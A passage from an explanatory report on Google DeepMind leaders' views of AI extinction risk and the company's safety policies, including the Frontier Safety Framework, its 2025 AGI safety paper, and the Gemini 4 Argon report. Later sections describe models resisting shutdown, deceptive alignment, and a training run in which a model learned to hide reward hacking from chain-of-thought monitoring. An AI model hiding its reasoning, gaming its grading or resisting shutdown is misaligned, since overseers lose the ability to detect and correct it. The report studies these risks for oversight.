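0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, or 15%.

They probably aren't independent, in which case the answer could be anything from 0% to 30%. It would be 0% if every future with AGI by 2028 also had a solution by then. It can't exceed 30%, the probability that there is no solution, and it would reach 30% only if AGI arrived in all of the futures without one.

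Legg's views suggest a figure below 15%. He thinks an AI needs excellent reasoning to be reliably ethical, so the advances that bring AGI should also help to align it. But fast progress leaves researchers less time, which suggests a higher figure. The calculation also doesn't account for the order of events. If AGI arrived in early 2027 and the solution in late 2028, this would count as a success, although people would have spent almost two years with a system they didn't know how to align.

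None of these figures is an estimate of the probability of extinction. An AGI that isn't properly aligned might still behave acceptably, or its developers might notice a problem and switch it off. Minimal AGI, which only has to match what most people can do, might be unable to kill everyone even if it tried. Estimating the probability of extinction would require multiplying the 15% by the chance that an AGI without proper alignment would kill everyone, and Legg gave TIME no number for that. The calculation also omits misuse, in which an AI does harm because its creators intend it to, and it stops in 2028, before the much stronger systems that Legg expects later.

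### Legg's post since August 2026

Legg is still chief AGI scientist, the title he held when he signed, and the August 2026 reshuffle that made Hassabis chair didn't change it. On 16 September 2026 Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays about AGI and its effects on society. Legg is also its managing editor and one of its three directors, with Hassabis and James Manyika of Google, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. The institute tells readers not to take its essays as Google's official view.

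Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, described the institute's aim as making complex academic research accessible to the public. This fits Legg's view in 2011 that the biggest obstacle was cultural. In their opening essay, the institute's three directors were more specific than the CAIS statement. They listed cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns, along with the possible loss of control over future systems that improve themselves.

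Legg also told the Financial Times for the launch that AI capabilities were advancing very fast and must not get ahead of safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just called for companies to slow their releases of frontier models without pausing, and Legg called the idea "interesting directionally" and "worth considering". His language was mild for someone who once ranked AI as the century's greatest risk, though he had already backed the July appeal for the means to slow development.

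He stood by his forecast of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to a Chinese report on the interview, 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). He disagreed with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who had declared after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that AGI was here. Legg thought Astra was impressive, but said it did not seem to meet even OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which requires a system to do most economically valuable cognitive work.

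### Ibrahim's reasons

Legg used to tell job applicants how soon AGI might come and what could go wrong, to see how they reacted. Many thought it "completely bonkers", he told TIME. Ibrahim took it seriously, and told the magazine that her conversations with Legg had made her worry about her children's future, given the risks of what the company was developing. She went through 50 hours of interviews before joining DeepMind in 2018.

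Ibrahim's worry is the best evidence that she had thought about AI's gravest risks before the CAIS statement. The evidence is indirect, because TIME didn't report which dangers she had in mind, and a parent might worry about jobs or surveillance instead. She also took the job, so she must have thought she could do more good inside the company than outside it, or at least that the risks did not rule out working there.

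In an interview on 9 June 2023, ten days after the statement appeared, Ibrahim named bias, safety and inequality as the risks to take seriously. "Safety" could include extinction, but bias and inequality are the kind of present harms that critics accused the statement's signatories of neglecting. Ibrahim, at least, hadn't dropped those concerns by signing. Her list also suggests that extinction wasn't foremost in her mind that week, or that she preferred not to dwell on it. This fits her role in safety, which was largely organisational, through the company's Operating Principles and safety councils.

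She was more direct three years later. Asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, she told Royle, "It's not zero" (*Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, 2026). She said anything beyond that would be guessing, and put her reluctance to guess down to "the engineer in me". But she thought it would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk".

Ibrahim based her argument on the growth of the internet and then social media. She said the people making investment decisions at the time hadn't discussed the risks together as they should have. She had been chief of staff to a leading venture capitalist, so she was partly criticizing her own former profession. She also took the pandemic as a reminder that people don't always see catastrophes coming, and thought apocalyptic science-fiction films could be cautionary tales.

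This explains her signature fairly well, if she already thought this in 2023. CAIS wanted to make it easier to discuss the most severe risks, and a person who considers silence irresponsible has reason to sign even without a view on how likely extinction is. But she gave this account three years later, in answer to a journalist's question, and it doesn't establish what persuaded her at the time. She also didn't describe how AI might cause extinction.

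Ibrahim, formerly Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, has been its chief AI readiness officer since January 2026. The new title fits what she told Royle, that she was concerned less with what the future would look like than with how people would get there. She wanted people to debate which diseases AI could help to cure, and to make sure that its benefits reached more than the handful of people who run AI companies. She loses sleep over whether the company is doing everything it can both to reduce the risks and to make the most of the opportunity.

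### Giving a number, or declining to

Legg gives numbers, but Ibrahim won't go beyond "not zero". The difference is partly due to their jobs. A researcher's forecast adds to a debate among colleagues, while an executive's estimate of the chance of human extinction becomes a headline about the company, as even "not zero" did.

The case for giving numbers is that other people can use them and argue with them. Because Legg gave a date for AGI, Patel could ask him what would have gone wrong if it hadn't arrived by 2029, and anyone can notice when the definition shifts. Numbers also make assumptions easier to see. The 15% calculation is too crude to plan around, but it shows that the answer depends heavily on whether progress towards AGI helps alignment or outruns it. One outcome can't prove a 50% forecast wrong, as Legg acknowledged in his joke about 2029, but a long series of such forecasts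 can be proved wrong.

Ibrahim's caution is also reasonable. There are no past AGIs from which to calculate a rate of disaster, so a percentage can make a hunch look like a measurement. Figures from different people also often describe different events. Royle cited Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within three decades alongside Amodei's 25% chance that the future goes "really, really badly", which could include much besides extinction. Ibrahim was equally sceptical of Elon Musk's prediction that AI will have made money irrelevant by 2036.

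Still, "not zero", like Hassabis's "nonzero", is very little help to a government deciding how much to spend on AI risk or how much delay to accept. Legg's answer to Kruel, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", was more useful. The uncertainty is enormous, but the range rules out a risk too small to bother with. Ibrahim could give a similarly wide range without abandoning her scruples as an engineer, and it would tell people roughly how worried to be.

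## How the signatures fit Google DeepMind's safety policy and conduct

DeepMind had rules about dangerous uses of AI well before its leaders signed the CAIS statement. When Google bought the company in 2014, Hassabis secured a promise that nobody would use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes, according to Perrigo. DeepMind's Operating Principles ruled out work on autonomous weapons, and an internal committee reviewed its projects.

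These rules restricted what people could do with AI but offered little protection against a system that pursued harmful goals of its own. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), published days before the CAIS statement, proposed a way to look for both dangers. Ten of its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, and others came from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. Hassabis, Legg and Ibrahim were not among them, so the paper is evidence of what the company's researchers thought that month, but only indirect evidence of what its leaders thought.

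### Two tests for extreme risk

Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test whether a model is capable of causing extreme harm and whether it is inclined to do so. They listed nine dangerous abilities, including cyberattack, deception, help with acquiring weapons, and escaping onto computers that the developer doesn't control. To assess a model's inclinations, testers would check whether it pursues long-term goals that nobody gave it, seeks power or resists shutdown.

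A model can pass one test and fail the other. A capable model with no bad tendencies is still dangerous in the hands of a terrorist, while a weak model can do little harm even if its tendencies are terrible. Shevlane and colleagues suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if it would be able to cause extreme harm when misused or misaligned. Its developer would need very strong controls, and very strong evidence that the model behaves well, before releasing it.

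"Model evaluation for extreme risks" defines "extreme" as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or a war between states. That is far short of extinction. But a model that could kill everyone could presumably kill tens of thousands, so tests for the lesser harm ought to catch it too, provided the testers know which abilities to look for.

The paper also recommended that developers delay or pause a training run if the results were worrying enough, and avoid firm promises to customers about release dates. Hassabis had objected to the March 2023 pause letter because nobody could monitor a worldwide halt. A company can pause its own training run without worldwide monitoring, though its competitors could continue theirs.

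### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind turned much of this into company policy in May 2024, when it issued the first Frontier Safety Framework. It published the latest edition, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, on 17 April 2026.

The policy starts with thresholds called "critical capability levels". The company works out how a model might lead to severe harm, then sets the level at the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. A model reaches the level for weapons of mass destruction if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale. AI research has two levels. A model reaches the lower one if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the higher one if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

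The company tests a new frontier model against these levels before its first external release, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. Because it doesn't test continuously, it sets an "alert threshold" for each critical level to flag models that might reach it before the next full assessment.

When a model sets off an alert, Google DeepMind draws up a response plan. Security measures are meant to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because a thief could remove its safeguards. Deployment measures include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring how people use it. If the model has reached a critical level, staff must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before release.

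Version 1.0 covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to the entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Version 2.0, in February 2025, specified more clearly which protections each level required. It also added deceptive alignment, in which an AI hides its real goals from the people overseeing it. Shah and Farquhar (2026), of the company's AGI safety team, wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that no other company had included a misalignment section in such a framework before.

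Version 3.0, in September 2025, added harmful manipulation, the use of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that it also covered models that might resist shutdown. Version 3.1 merged the sections on misalignment and AI research and added "tracked capability levels", lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm.

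One of the new thresholds concerns loss of control. A model reaches it when it understands its own situation, and can evade basic oversight, well enough that the company cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". The company must then periodically assess the risks of both using the model internally and releasing it.

The Framework is weaker on training than the 2023 paper. If a model passes a critical level, Google DeepMind requires adequate security for its weights before developing it further. But the deployment safeguards apply only to releases and, for misalignment and AI research, to high-risk internal use. The company could therefore keep training a model it considered too dangerous to release.

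It can also take competitors into account. If another company has already released an equally capable model with poor safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little risk. That is reasonable for any single release, but if every company reasoned this way, the most careless one would set the standard for all of them. The Framework acknowledges a related problem, that some protections do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them.

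### The AGI safety paper of April 2025

The company's fullest account of how it might build AGI safely is a 145-page paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). Legg was one of its 30 authors. The paper divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. A mistake happens when an AI doesn't realise it will cause harm. For example, an agent might overload a power line because it doesn't know the line needs repair. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

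The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It argues that ordinary engineering practices such as testing would handle most mistakes, and that structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which one developer can't easily supply.

The paper relies on the Frontier Safety Framework to prevent misuse. It has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model to pursue the right goals. This is hard once a model knows more than its overseers, so the paper suggests using AI to help them. For example, two copies of a model might show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. The second line assumes that this training has failed. Developers treat the model like an employee they don't trust, limiting its access and monitoring what it does. Legg had told Patel that containing a really powerful system was probably not a winning strategy, but the paper uses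 containment as a fallback, and for a less powerful system than he may have had in mind.

Shah and colleagues gave existential risks "that permanently destroy humanity" as clear examples of severe harm, and left it to society to decide which lesser harms also count. But they planned for an AI as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They left new risks from superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to future work, although many arguments about extinction concern such systems.

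They waited because they thought AI's abilities probably wouldn't leap ahead without large increases in computing power and research effort, so developers should see new dangers coming. They also thought it plausible that AI would start to automate AI research, and that each improvement would then speed up the next. These assumptions are compatible, because an advance could still take a lot of work even if AI did that work quickly. But together they could leave researchers very little time to do that "future work", and the paper treats powerful AI by 2030 as plausible.

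"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" also leaves out governance, while calling it "equally if not more important" than the technical work. It says that if one incautious developer raced ahead, restraint by the others might not accomplish much. Making extinction risk a global priority, as the CAIS statement asks, is largely a job for governments, so the paper covers the part that a company can attempt alone. Even that part is a research agenda with many unsolved problems. The simplest argument that the models of 2025 were safe was that they were too weak to cause severe harm, and the paper warns that this argument might soon stop applying.

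### The safety councils

Legg and Ibrahim both had formal roles in applying these policies. When the AGI paper came out, Legg led Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, which analysed extreme risks from future systems and recommended precautions. Ibrahim and Helen King, another executive, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviewed research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI Principles. Legg's council was closer to the subject of the CAIS statement than Ibrahim's, which dealt with a wider range of harms.

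The councils' power is harder to gauge. Version 3.1 of the Framework leaves decisions about risk to "the appropriate governance function", and its governance section is a single paragraph that names no council or person. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called that section thin and found that the policy still relied on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Google could also change the principles that Ibrahim's council applied, and had done so two months before the AGI paper appeared.

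### The weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025, the day Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its Framework, Google removed its promises not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Google had made them in 2018, after employees protested its work on a Pentagon drone-surveillance program.

Hassabis announced the change in a blog post with James Manyika, which said that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. Later that month, Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) reported a longer defence, in which Hassabis said that many companies and countries now had capable models and that much of the technology had become a commodity. He also said that Western democratic values were under threat and that Google was "duty bound"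 to help where it was uniquely suited, for instance by developing defences against cyber and biological attacks. He remained opposed to lethal autonomous weapons.

The two halves of this defence are hard to reconcile. If AI is a commodity, a democratic government could buy it from another company, so Google's refusal would matter little. Its refusal would matter if Google really is uniquely suited to help, but then so does its decision to take part. Hassabis's example of biological defence is a good reason to work with governments, but it doesn't explain why Google also had to drop the promise about weapons, since a company can work on vaccines or network security without building weapons.

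Perrigo reported that by April 2025 Google was selling AI services, including DeepMind's AI, to the American and Israeli militaries. In 2026 a core contributor to the AGI safety paper resigned from Google DeepMind. He said he had tried and failed to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons.

The episode bears mainly on whether the company's voluntary commitments can be trusted. Hassabis had made the pledge a condition of selling his company, but it was dropped when competition and politics changed. The Frontier Safety Framework is also voluntary, and Google DeepMind expects to revise it substantially. The episode's connection to the CAIS statement is indirect. Killing people with AI-guided weapons is grave but isn't extinction, and the statement contains no promise about military work, although a loss of control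 would be worse if the system were already connected to weapons.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had told the White House in 2023 it would publish such information, and had made similar promises at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

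In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of a breach of trust, Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust' over delayed Gemini*. Their open letter to Hassabis, published by the campaign group PauseAI (2025), cited three of Google's Seoul promises: to test models before deploying them, with independent evaluators "as appropriate"; to be open about the process; and to disclose what part governments and other outsiders played in it. The parliamentarians complained that a month after the release Google had published only a minimal document.

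The company denied breaking its word. "We're fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments," a spokesperson told TIME. The claim is easiest to defend on testing, since the phrase "as appropriate" lets the company decide when it needs outside evaluators. It is much harder to defend on openness, because people were using the model for more than a month before the public had a detailed account of the tests.

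Nobody showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro was capable of a catastrophe, so the delay probably had no effect on the risk of extinction. But it affects how far outsiders can rely on the company's policy, because the Framework depends on Google DeepMind's own tests and judgment of the results. Published reports are one of the few ways for others to check them. A month's delay would be much more serious for a model that had reached a critical capability level. Hassabis's 2026 proposal also begins with companies volunteering their models for testing, and this dispute is a fair argument for keeping that stage short.

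### Gemini 4 Argon

Google published much more about Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers independent testing for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation, and has a long section on loss of control. It also covers faster AI research, which is one of the Framework's critical levels, and reports that AI was automating parts of Google's AI research but had not significantly accelerated it as a whole.

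The report also described a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's chain of thought. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut without doing the task properly, such as when a coding model writes a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. The training run was small and "not part of any production model", according to a passage that Cheng (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

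The model learned to mention the shortcuts less often. Terms associated with hacking became 61% rarer in its reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that its reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty was very likely the cause.

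A rough calculation, which is not Google's, shows how much harder the monitoring became. Suppose the model hacked 100 times at the start, and that the 26% rise in signs of hacking reflects an equal rise in hacks. It would then have hacked 126 times at the end, and the number of silent hacks would have gone from about 11 to

126 × 0.364 ≈ 46.

Somebody who relied on the reasoning to catch hacks would have missed about four times as many, while seeing far less talk of hacking.

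The AGI safety paper had warned of this in 2025, noting that using a monitor as a training signal might teach an AI to hide bad behaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, presented the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. They also reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, though it tried to game its grading in rare cases during training.

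Of the three episodes, this one bears most directly on extinction, because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to notice that it is pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Shortcuts in a small training run endanger nobody, but Google showed that a well-meant penalty can make this method less reliable. The company also deserves credit for disclosing the error, since outsiders were unlikely to discover it in an internal experiment.

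But Cheng pointed out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, scored higher than any current model on a test of how well models can control what they write in their chain of thought. A model with that ability might find it easier to keep a plan out of its written reasoning. Nobody knew this about Gemini 3.1 Pro when Google released it, because the test didn't exist yet.
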